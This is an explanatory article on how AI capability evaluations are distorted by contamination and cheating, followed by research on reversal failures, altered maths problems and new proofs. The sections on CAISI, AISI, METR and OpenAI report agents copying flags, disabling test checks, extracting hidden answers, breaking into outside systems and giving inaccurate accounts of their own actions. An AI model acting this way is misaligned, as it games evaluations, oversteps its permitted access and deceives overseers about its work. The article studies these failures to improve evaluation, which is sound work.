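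Three models each faced 180 tasks, and the number of successes rose from 68 to 130 out of a possible 540. The logs of the searching agent contained 71 cases of cheating. In 63, the agent copied a flag from an outside source, and in the other eight it followed a write-up. These cases are enough to explain the whole gain of 62, although some of the attempts may have failed or involved tasks the agent could have solved anyway. In one case, the agent installed a software package made for running the benchmark and read the flag from it.

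Searching the web can also be legitimate, since human players often look up techniques. On one task, the agent searched for common types of capture-the-flag (CTF) puzzle, read a general guide, and then found and exploited the flaw itself. If evaluators block the web completely, they may underestimate what an agent could do for a real attacker, who would have web access.

Lee and colleagues also entered agents in five live competitions in 2025, before anyone had published solutions. The agents solved 6.3% of the live tasks, compared with 14.4% of the old ones. The competitions had similar difficulty ratings, but the live tasks may still have been harder, because the ratings apply to whole events and not to single tasks. The old tasks may have exaggerated how good the models were, but the three models ranked in the same order on both sets.

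In another experiment, the researchers told two models to rely only on their own reasoning and not on "any pre-trained knowledge". In runs without web search, successes fell from 49 to 35 out of 360 when the models were given this instruction. Lee and colleagues attribute much of the original score to contamination. But the instruction could also have discouraged the models from using ordinary security knowledge, which they were supposed to use.

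### CAISI's search through its own logs

In late 2025, CAISI searched the logs of its past tests for cheating. A log records everything an agent wrote, every command it ran and every result it got back. Hamin and Edelman, who describe the project, define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluators built it, in a way that makes the result invalid. By this definition, a model can cheat without breaking a stated rule or understanding that it is doing anything wrong. CAISI reasons that a score can mislead people whatever the model intended.

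There were too many logs for people to read, so CAISI used AI models as reviewers. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes the method:

1. Each reviewer receives the full log, a list of known ways to cheat on that benchmark, and examples of what to flag and what to ignore.
2. It also receives the score and the intended solution. This matters for CTF puzzles, whose flags are hidden in such odd places that a legitimate solution can look like a trick.
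3. The reviewer names any cheating it finds, points to the relevant messages and gives its confidence from 1 to 10.
4. The system averages the confidence of several reviewers and reports cases that score at least 5.

If three reviewers scored a case 8, 6 and 2, the average would be 5.3 and the system would report it. People then checked every reported case in which cheating had led to success.

| Benchmark | What the models did | Share of logs with a success due to cheating |
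|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Found flags or walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up newer versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks in the code to pass the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, CAISI's own version | Crashed the target server by brute force instead of using the specified flaw | 4.8% |

On Cybench, GPT-5 found answers online for three of the 40 tasks and o3 did so for one. The reviewers found no other model succeeding this way. In one log, GPT-5 downloaded a write-up, searched it for the letters that begin that competition's flags, and submitted what it found. CAISI also discovered that agents had obtained a Cybench flag without going online, from a configuration file where someone had accidentally left it.

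These successes were rare compared with the leak in FB15k, where reversed facts revealed 70.3% of the test answers. Every model trained on FB15k received the leaked triples, but an agent has to find the right write-up and extract the answer.

The 0.3% is a lower bound and an average over many models, most of which never succeeded in this way. The three tasks on which GPT-5 did make up 7.5% of the benchmark, so its score could have been up to 7.5 points too high, while most other scores were unaffected. Even rare cheating can therefore distort comparisons between models, and it puts models that follow the spirit of the instructions at a disadvantage.

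Failed attempts were much more common. Every model tried to guess a flag on at least one Cybench task, and some did so in most of their attempts, but no guess was right.

Successful cheating is not rare on some benchmarks. CAISI cites the testing company Scale AI, which found that models' performance fell by about 15% when it blocked access to Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain, June 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.8 retrieved 63% of its successful fixes on SWE-bench Pro instead of working them out. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) attributes that figure to an AI auditor's review of 731 runs.

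CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends reviewing logs for each new model as well as each new benchmark, because a new model may find new ways to cheat. It also recommends removing leaked files and limiting internet access to what the task needs. CAISI now runs its coding tests offline. In its hacking tests, agents can install software and visit a short list of approved sites, because CAISI had seen agents use the web legitimately to read documentation.

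CAISI also found fault with its own instructions. It had never told models not to look up Cybench flags. Its CVE-Bench instructions were too strict, forbidding models to look up any further details of a flaw, although a human researcher would normally download and study the program's source code. CAISI advises evaluators to state only the rules they intend to enforce. Evaluators can discard the affected runs if violations are rare, or have the scoring program mark those runs as failures if violations are common.

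### Where 1,056 flags came from

CAISI looked for known kinds of cheating. In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) instead examined the evidence behind each success. They ran six strong models on 240 tasks from four benchmarks, including Cybench, and traced where each of the 1,056 captured flags first appeared.

| How the flag first appeared | Flags | Share |
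|---|---|---|
| After an attack recorded in the log | 770 | 72.9% |
| Worked out in the model's reasoning, as confirmed by human reviewers | 115 | 10.9% |
| Exposed in the test environment, with no recorded attack | 151 | 14.3% |
| Recalled from training or looked up online | 17 | 1.6% |
| Guessed, leaked in another way or unclear | 3 | 0.3% |

Agents here were almost nine times as likely to come across an exposed flag as to recall one from a public write-up or look it up. Only the benchmark's developers can fix the exposed flags, because the problem doesn't depend on the model's training data or web access.

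Some of the 151 exposed flags may have been fair successes. An agent that prints all the readable text in a program may be starting a proper analysis, or it may find the flag in that text without any analysis. On an easy puzzle, printing the text can be most of the intended solution. Milner and colleagues acknowledge that even a human reviewer can't always tell an exploit from a shortcut. Security researchers who rechecked a sample of the runs without seeing the automatic verdicts agreed with 86.7% of the verdicts that no attack had taken place.

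On Cybench, 31.0% of the captured flags in Milner and colleagues' study had neither a recorded attack nor a confirmed derivation behind them. CAISI's 0.3% is a share of all logs, including failures. The typical model in the study captured a flag in 36% of its Cybench runs, so the figure comparable to CAISI's is roughly 0.31 × 0.36 = 11%. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from the exposed flags, which CAISI did not count as a separate kind of cheating. The models in the study were also newer than CAISI's.

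In one Cybench task, Claude Opus 4.8 could not reach the website it was supposed to attack. It instead found the write-up in the competition organisers' public code repository and copied the flag from it. The write-up described the correct attack, but the model carried out none of it. Ordinary scoring would have recorded a success, even though the task was impossible as set up.

Milner and colleagues also tried to detect such cases with a simple keyword search of the command that first produced the flag. The search matched 28.2% of the flags backed by an attack and 29.0% of the unsupported ones, so it could not distinguish between them. The same command can be honest work or a shortcut, depending on what came before it. Evaluators therefore need to review the whole sequence of actions, as CAISI's reviewers did.

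### Attempts to cheat and inflated scores

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, counted attempts to cheat in its own hacking tests. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, defines cheating as trying to reach a task's goal by a route the task shouldn't allow, either by going outside the task's scope or by doing something its rules forbid. Failed attempts count. Hamin and Edelman count only successes, but include those that broke no stated rule, so the two organisations' rates aren't comparable.

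AISI used an AI monitor to search the logs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates:

| Model | Share of runs with an attempt to cheat |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% (67 of 475) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

The models searched the web for solutions, attacked systems that weren't part of the task, and probed the testing software for answers, though nobody had prompted them to cheat. The rates are lower bounds, because the monitor may have missed some cases. AISI found no clear link between cheating and ability, and thinks the details of a model's training matter more. If the other models had about 475 runs each, gaps of two or three points could easily be due to chance, but the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview probably isn't.

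The 14.1% rate includes many failed attempts to cheat, so it isn't the share of successes that were false. A failed attempt may even lower a score by using up time that the model could have spent on the task. AISI's staff read the logs by hand before publishing any capability result. To the best of AISI's knowledge, none of its published results includes a success gained by cheating, though it can't rule out cheating that nobody noticed.

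Asking a model what it did is not a reliable substitute for reading the logs. When AISI asked models afterwards whether they had done anything suspicious or prohibited, the models did not consistently admit it, and they described their actions as wrong less than half the time. Some of these answers may have come from genuine misunderstandings of the rules.

The models' written reasoning did not reliably reveal cheating either. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for 87% of the actions that counted as cheating, because the model controls when it reasons in writing. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the cheating in 40% of cases. In other cases, a model's reasoning addressed whether an action would be cheating, and the model then took that action anyway.

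A faulty test can lead a model to try to break into real systems. AISI misconfigured one task, which made it impossible. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's systems, and set off a security alert. AISI says the attempt could have succeeded if its systems had been less secure.

### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

Evaluators who find tainted runs have to decide how to score them. In June 2026, METR published a test of GPT-5.6 Sol in which this choice changed the result by a factor of more than 20.

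*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the "time horizon", METR's measure of software ability. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human expert time, at which it is expected to succeed half the time. This length reflects the task's difficulty, not how long the model works on it. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took experts between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always solved about a third, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest.

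METR runs a model six times on each of more than a hundred tasks, then fits a curve that shows how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. In a simple version of such a curve, with t for the length of the task and h for the time horizon,

chance of success = 1 / (1 + t/h)

so the chance is 50% when t equals h. The real curve also has an adjustable steepness. In the simple version, a success rate of p on tasks of length t gives

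h = t × p / (1 − p)

Suppose a model attempts 16-hour tasks ten times. It succeeds honestly three times, fails honestly three times, and gets the answer by cheating four times. The horizon then depends on how the evaluators score the four tainted runs:

- As failures, the success rate is 3 out of 10 and h = 16 × 0.3 / 0.7 = 6.9 hours.
- If they are dropped, it is 3 out of 6 and h = 16 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 16 hours.
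- As successes, it is 7 out of 10 and h = 16 × 0.7 / 0.3 = 37.3 hours.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR reported the horizon under all three rules:

| Treatment of tainted runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
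| Drop | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks.

Counting tainted runs as failures probably makes the estimate too low, because a model that took a shortcut might have been able to do the task honestly. But the true figure could still be below 11.3 hours, because any cheating the reviewers missed counts as success.

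Counting them as successes makes the estimate too high, because it credits the model with software work it did not do. The result was also far above 16 hours, the point beyond which METR considers horizon estimates unreliable because its current tasks include too few long ones.

Dropping the runs is fair only if cheating is unrelated to difficulty. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the work or appear to finish it. If a model cheats mostly when it is stuck, dropping those runs removes many that would have failed without cheating, so the estimate is too high. In the example above, if all four cheating runs would have failed, the true success rate is 30%, not 50%.

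Dropping runs also discards data on long tasks, where METR has the least to spare. Several informative long tasks were left with no data, which is why the confidence interval extends to 11,400 hours. Illegitimate successes are not limited to one model. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports an earlier METR finding that at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours were illegitimate.

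Researchers could split a score on FB15k into leaked and clean parts because the leaked items were the same for every model. When an agent can find the answer during a test, its own behaviour determines which runs are leaked, so the remaining runs aren't a fair sample of what it can do.

Evaluators can instead close the loophole and run the task again. Anthropic did this when it discovered that Claude Opus 4.6 had found 11 answers in unintended ways on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online. After Anthropic blocked the leaks, the model still got eight of the 11 right, so marking all 11 wrong would have understated its ability. Repeating runs takes time, though, and METR's evaluations already take at least one to two weeks. A model may also find another loophole.

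METR concluded that none of the three numbers was a robust measure of GPT-5.6 Sol's ability. Using other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI progress instead, it judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals in software and research work, and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI research. This judgement is reasonable but weaker than an independent measurement, because OpenAI supplied the other scores and METR can't tell from a past trend whether a new model differs from it. OpenAI also had to approve the published report, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

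### When taking the answer shows the ability

In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems to look for the solutions to ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark. Any ExploitGym score obtained this way would be invalid, but the break-in was itself evidence of hacking ability. OpenAI said the incident implied that such abilities apply in real-world settings.

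A model that finds a stolen answer key for a virology test hasn't shown that it knows any virology. In a hacking test, however, evaluators have to look at how the model got the answer. Downloading a public write-up takes little skill, but breaking into a protected system to reach one may take more skill than the original task. If evaluators mark both runs as failures without checking further, they could miss the test's most important result, which is that the model can break into a protected system.

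### Flaws that nobody had recorded

According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, Claude Mythos Preview found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. There were no write-ups of these flaws to recall or look up, and the same was true of the two new flaws that OpenAI's Astra found. Finding such flaws is therefore much better evidence of inference than capturing a flag. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated the model on a par with elite security researchers but said it had found no entirely new classes of flaw.

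In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on the model. Epoch AI distinguished between finding a flaw and exploiting it, which means turning the flaw into a working attack.

The evidence on exploiting flaws was strong. Epoch AI combined about 15 hacking benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Cybench contributed little to this lead because the model was already near the maximum score. Much of the lead came from newer benchmarks such as ExploitGym, which has 898 real flaws. The model is given a description of each flaw and must exploit the flaw to run its own code on the target, and an AI judge checks that it used the intended flaw. But these flaws are already known, so the model could still have benefited from recalling them.

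Epoch AI knew of no benchmark for finding software flaws that was still hard enough to separate the best models, so it counted newly recorded flaws instead. The number of newly recorded serious flaws at 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. The rise coincided with Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview so they could secure their software.

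The project also came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model. A 262% increase means 3.6 times as many flaws, and organisations that searched several times as hard might have found that many with an older model. The rise therefore doesn't show that Mythos Preview was better at finding flaws than earlier models.

The results on curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, are a counter-example. Curl is one of the most heavily checked programs in the world, and its maintainers had reportedly already used several AI tools to look for flaws. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools. But nobody knows how many flaws remain in curl, so Mythos Preview may have found little because it is weak or because earlier checks had left little to find.

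Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was a large advance in exploiting flaws, but that its advantage in finding them on a fixed budget was unclear. Epoch thought the model's main advantages in finding flaws were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws mattered. These can still help in practice, because people have to check every reported flaw.

To compare two models' ability to find flaws, evaluators would need to give both the same unexamined code and the same budget. The closest test Epoch AI identified is a private Anthropic benchmark in which models look for flaws and try to exploit them. Mythos Preview made the target program crash 76.7% of the time, compared with 61.5% for Claude Opus 4.8. Because the benchmark tests both skills together, it can't show how much of that gap comes from finding flaws.

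## Reversed questions, altered questions and unsolved problems

Discovering an unknown software flaw is clear evidence of inference, but few subjects offer evidence as clear. Researchers have therefore also tested for inference more directly, by asking for a known fact in reverse, changing the details of a known question, or giving a model a problem that nobody has solved.

### The reversal curse

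A program could answer most of FB15k and WN18 by reversing stored facts, but language models turned out to be surprisingly bad at this. For *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) invented celebrities that no model could have read about, such as Uriah Hawthorne, the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*. They wrote 30 facts with the name first, 30 with the description first and 30 in both orders, and paraphrased each one 30 times. They then fine-tuned GPT-3 (continued its training) on these sentences and asked it about the facts in both directions.

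| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

For the name-first facts, GPT-3 gave the correct name no higher a probability than a random one. The 30 facts in both orders were meant to teach the model that such statements can be reversed, but neither they nor the model's size made a difference.

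When the fact was in its prompt, along with three worked examples, GPT-3 reversed every statement correctly. It could not do the same with facts stored in its weights, the numbers a model learns in training.

The team also tested GPT-4 on real celebrities. GPT-4 named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given those parents, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name him as her son. This is weaker evidence because nobody outside OpenAI knows which order the training data used, and GPT-4 may have been declining to identify private people.

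The usual explanation is that these models learn to predict each word from the words before it. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that training on "A is B" rewards a model for predicting B after A, but the reverse question requires it to predict A after B. For an idealised model, *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves that training on facts in one direction leaves the weights that would store the other direction at zero. TransE, the embedding model introduced with FB15k, doesn't have this problem because it uses the same vector for an entity as subject and as object, so learning a fact in one direction also prepares the model for the other.

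### Relations and word order

Reversing a fact can mean two different things: swapping a relation for its inverse, or changing the order of the names. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, separated them by training small language models on sentences made from knowledge-graph triples. Suppose the training text says "A is the father of B", where B is male:

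- "Who is the son of A?" requires the inverse relation, but the answer, B, still comes after A.
- "Who is the father of B?" uses the original relation, but the model has to get from B back to A.

With suitable training, the models correctly answered more than 95% of questions like the one about the son. They did far worse when the names were in reverse order, even for symmetric relations such as "friend". When the training text gave facts about people's jobs in both orders, the gap almost disappeared. So the models had learned which relations are inverses, as the Inverse Model did on WN18, but could not use this knowledge when the names were in the opposite order from the training text.

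They also needed many examples to learn the rule. GPT-2, a small pretrained model, correctly completed 6% of inverse statements about unfamiliar people before extra training, under 40% after training on 30,000 sample families, and 99% after 50,000. Each prompt contained the original fact, so the model may partly have learned to repeat the right name from a very short list, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge.

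### What happens when training fixes the problem

Developers can add reversed statements to the training data. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, had a model read the training documents in its prompt and write reversals and other conclusions from them. Fine-tuning on the original sentences about celebrities gave almost no correct reversals, but fine-tuning with the model's additions included did about as well as putting all the sentences in the prompt. This makes the model more useful, but when it gives a correct reversal, it may now be recalling a sentence from its training data.

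Another fix is to hide words anywhere in a sentence and train the model to fill them in. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) tested this on 20,000 artificial facts. The training data contained all but 200 of them in both directions. An ordinary next-word model scored close to 0% on the 200 missing reversals, although a program with the Inverse Model's rule could answer them easily. A model trained to fill in hidden words scored 100%.

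However, the score fell to 0% if training never hid the name that the reversed question asks for, so the model needed direct practice at predicting such names from the rest of the sentence. The models' internal representations of the two directions of a fact were also far apart. Coda-Forno and colleagues found no consistent step leading from one to the other, though their method could detect only linear ones. Although the models appeared to infer the reversed fact, they seem to have stored two facts instead of learning to reverse one.

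### Reversal in stronger models

The strongest models still do worse on reversed questions, but the gap is much smaller. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Without reasoning first, GPT-5 correctly answered 82.9% of direct questions and 74% of reversed ones about facts it could complete when shown the original passage. With reasoning, the gap shrank from nine points to two.

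Reversed questions were no harder than direct ones in multiple-choice form. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models store the connection in both directions but have trouble retrieving it. Another explanation is that the answer options turn a reversed question into several direct ones. A model that can't name the band that played its first concert at the Boardwalk club can still recall where each listed band first played. Reasoning could help in the same way, by letting the model propose candidates and check each one.

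| System | Where the fact is | Correct reversals |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse Model on WN18 | Stored triples | 95.3% |
| GPT-3 after fine-tuning | Weights | 0.0–0.1% |
| GPT-3 | Prompt | 100% |
| GPT-5 without reasoning | Weights | 74% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | Weights | about 93% |

These percentages come from different tests, but they differ enough to show that how hard it is to reverse a fact depends on the system and on where the fact is stored. For a language model, reversal can be trivial if the fact is in the prompt and impossible if the fact is only in the weights. An evaluator checking whether a model has lost some hazardous knowledge should therefore ask for it in both directions. If users can give the model documents or a search tool, the evaluator should also test the model with those.

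### Changing the names and numbers

A model that has memorised a question may fail if the details change. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) tested this on GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. They turned 100 problems into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, and added conditions to keep the answers sensible, such as requiring whole numbers. They filled in each template 50 times to get 5,000 variants.

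Of the 25 models tested, 21 did better on the original questions than on a typical set of variants. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names did. The researchers suggested contamination as one explanation, and hypothesised that the models were imitating solutions from their training data instead of reasoning.

Small drops are easy to misread, however. Suppose a model answers 85 of the 100 original questions correctly and 82% of the variants, with the templates divided like this:

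| Number of templates | Original question | Variants correct | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | Right | 100% | 0 |
| 15 | Right | 60% | +0.4 |
| 15 | Wrong | 20% | −0.2 |

The average difference is

(15 × 0.4 − 15 × 0.2) / 100 = 0.03

or three points. Its standard error, which measures how much the result would typically vary with a different choice of templates, is the standard deviation of the differences divided by the square root of the number of templates:

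0.171 / √100 = 0.017

The 95% confidence interval is therefore 3 ± 1.96 × 1.7 points, or −0.4 to 6.4, so the true drop could be zero.

A model tends to pass or fail variants of the same template together. An analyst who treated the 5,000 variants as independent and the original score as exact would get a standard error of only 0.5 points and consider the same drop overwhelmingly significant. Writing 500 variants per template instead of 50 would barely reduce the standard error, while using four times as many templates would halve it.

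Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, re-tested 20 of the models with a method that accounts for this. Only eight showed a statistically significant change. The other 12 may still have had small drops that 100 templates are too few to detect. Chance also seems unlikely to explain why 21 of the original 25 models did worse on the variants. If each model were equally likely to do better or worse, at least 21 would do worse about once in 2,200 tries.

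But all the models faced the same questions, so if the variants were slightly harder, nearly every model would do worse without having memorised anything. Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to keep the numbers in a similar range, but Długosz and colleagues found that the numbers in the variants were larger overall. Adjusting for this removed the significant drop in half of the remaining cases. The models were also tested with four other formats for the worked examples in the prompt, some of which had the model write a short program to do the arithmetic. For five of the eight models, the drop was not significant in any of the four. Memorised questions may still explain some of the drop, but so may weak arithmetic and sensitivity to the prompt.

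### Clauses that don't matter

The largest drops in the 2024 study, of up to 65%, came from adding a clause that should not affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. Two of the models subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated this test with GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The original study's questions with added clauses were never released, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 945 new ones. On the full set, scores dropped by close to as much as in the original study. GPT-5.5 then checked the added clauses and judged only 117 of them irrelevant. Many of the others gave a second price or weight that a careful reader might have used. On the 117, scores fell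 by at most two points, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

This is good evidence that ambiguous questions caused much of the drop in the repeat and probably some of the drop in the original. The evidence about the original is less conclusive than the post suggests. Small kiwis still count as kiwis, so the mistake in that problem was real. Using a language model to decide which clauses are irrelevant may also favour clauses that language models find easy to ignore. A second AI checker kept 36% of the questions instead of 12%, though the drop disappeared with its selection too. With 117 questions, a score of about 95% has a standard error of two points, so the test could easily miss a small effect.

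### Generated benchmarks and familiar tasks

Some newer benchmarks generate new questions for each test. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) uses programs to produce problems of 44 types, from sorting to Sudoku, with more than 10¹⁵ possible problems of each type. Other programs solve each problem, so the benchmark has a reliable answer key and can accept every valid answer. Even a training set with a trillion problems of one type would have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a newly generated problem of that type.

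Among the 101 models tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 56.21% on the hardest group of tasks, and Llama 3.3 70B scored 27.16%. Without access to tools, overall accuracy fell by about 17% for GPT-5 and 44% for the much smaller GPT-5-nano. If a model writes a program to solve a Sudoku, the score reflects its ability to choose and write the program, not to work through the puzzle.

This approach needs problems that a program can solve, which rules out most questions in biology. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Islam, Baghbanzadeh et al., 2026) instead used AI models to write multiple-choice questions from textbooks. To make the answer key more reliable, Gemini 3.1 Pro first constructed a chain of reasoning and then wrote a question to fit it. Claude Opus 4.6 checked the result. Experts solved a random 10% of the questions and found errors in 3%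 of the machine learning questions they solved and in none of the finance questions. The questions are new, but the tested models may have been trained on the textbooks. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 were also among the 12 models tested, and their role in building the benchmark could have given them an advantage.

Even when a benchmark generates new questions, a model may have already practised that type of question. One of BeyondBench's tasks is the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs. The standard method works for any number of disks, and many web pages and textbooks explain it. A model that has learned the method can solve a stack it has never seen by following known steps. Nwadike and colleagues count this familiarity as a form of contamination. Srivastava and colleagues argue instead that learning a general strategy from similar problems is genuine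 learning and is what their benchmark should measure.

Which view is right depends on what the score is for. If a company wants a model to solve more problems of the same type, practice is a legitimate advantage, as it is for a human employee. If a safety team uses the score to predict how the model will handle an unfamiliar task, practice makes the prediction too optimistic. To check for this, evaluators can hold back whole types of problem instead of individual questions. Lampinen and colleagues did something similar. They invented a mathematical procedure called "derivatoids", trained a model on some combinations of its rules and tested it on others. The model generally did better with the examples in its prompt than after fine-tuning on them. But an invented procedure can still resemble a familiar one, as this one resembles differentiation in calculus.

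### Erdős problems that already had solutions

An unsolved problem seems to avoid all of this, since there is no answer to memorise. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, announced on social media that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on 11 others. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician, left more than a thousand problems, many still unsolved.

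The announcement was wrong. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website listing the problems, called it "a dramatic misrepresentation". "Open" on his site means only that he doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published solutions that he had missed. Weil deleted the post.

GPT-5 had retrieved existing solutions rather than discovered new proofs, which was still useful because old results can be hard to find. The mistake was to assume that a problem listed as "open" on one website had no existing solution. The natural shortcut baseline for an unsolved problem is therefore a thorough literature search, preferably with the same AI tools. This matters more for obscure problems, because fewer people will have looked for an earlier solution.

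### A proof that nobody had

In November 2026 it became much harder to argue that models only recall. Theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson (November 2026) reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic and then OpenAI had released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s. Lance Fortnow (November 2026), who works in the same field, called it "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year" in *VP ≠ VNP*.

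The problem is about two ways to turn a square table of numbers into a single number. For a table with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row,

determinant = ad − bc

permanent = ad + bc

For larger tables, the determinant and the permanent are both sums of many such products and differ only in the signs. A table with 20 rows has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ products, but a well-known shortcut computes its determinant with only a few thousand multiplications. The new proofs show that the permanent has no comparable shortcut. The number of additions and multiplications it needs grows faster than any fixed power of the number of rows.

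Both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument. Lean can confirm that a proof is correct but not that it is new, since a copied proof would also pass. The evidence that these proofs are new is the problem's history. Unlike the entries on Bloom's list, VP ≠ VNP was a central question that specialists had worked on for more than four decades, so they could hardly have overlooked a published proof. The models may have recalled many known techniques, as any mathematician would, but they could not have recalled the proof itself, so by any reasonable standard they reached it by inference.

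Unsolved problems still make awkward benchmarks. Failing to solve one is little evidence of a model's limits, because every human expert has failed too. Each problem is also useful only until a solution is published. The published proofs can now enter training data, so a later model that proves VP ≠ VNP may be reciting them.

### From proofs to hazardous tasks

The proofs mean that developers can no longer dismiss concerns about dangerous capabilities by assuming that the strongest models, in any field, can only repeat what people have already published. But the proofs don't show that a model could design a new pathogen, because most hazardous tasks lack the easy and reliable way to check an answer that mathematics has.

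Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a correct proof each time it tries. The chance of at least one success in 5,000 attempts is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993

and Lean can pick out the correct one. If the same model proposed 5,000 laboratory procedures, with the same chance of success for each, about five would work. Somebody would have to find them by experiment, which could take days or weeks per attempt and might give unclear results. A model that is usually wrong can therefore be extremely valuable in mathematics and nearly useless in a laboratory.

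Hacking is closer to mathematics in this respect, because an attack on a copy of a program either works or doesn't, and a model can often find out in seconds and try again. Success on open mathematical problems is therefore a more worrying sign of what models might do in hacking than in biology. It is not direct evidence for either, since the skills are different.

Evaluators also have trouble checking answers. They can't safely build a new weapon design to see whether it would work, so they have to rely on substitutes. OpenAI's tests with unpublished experimental data, on which Astra missed the thresholds, are among the closest biological equivalents to an unsolved problem. The model has to predict results that only the evaluators know, so they can score its predictions automatically.
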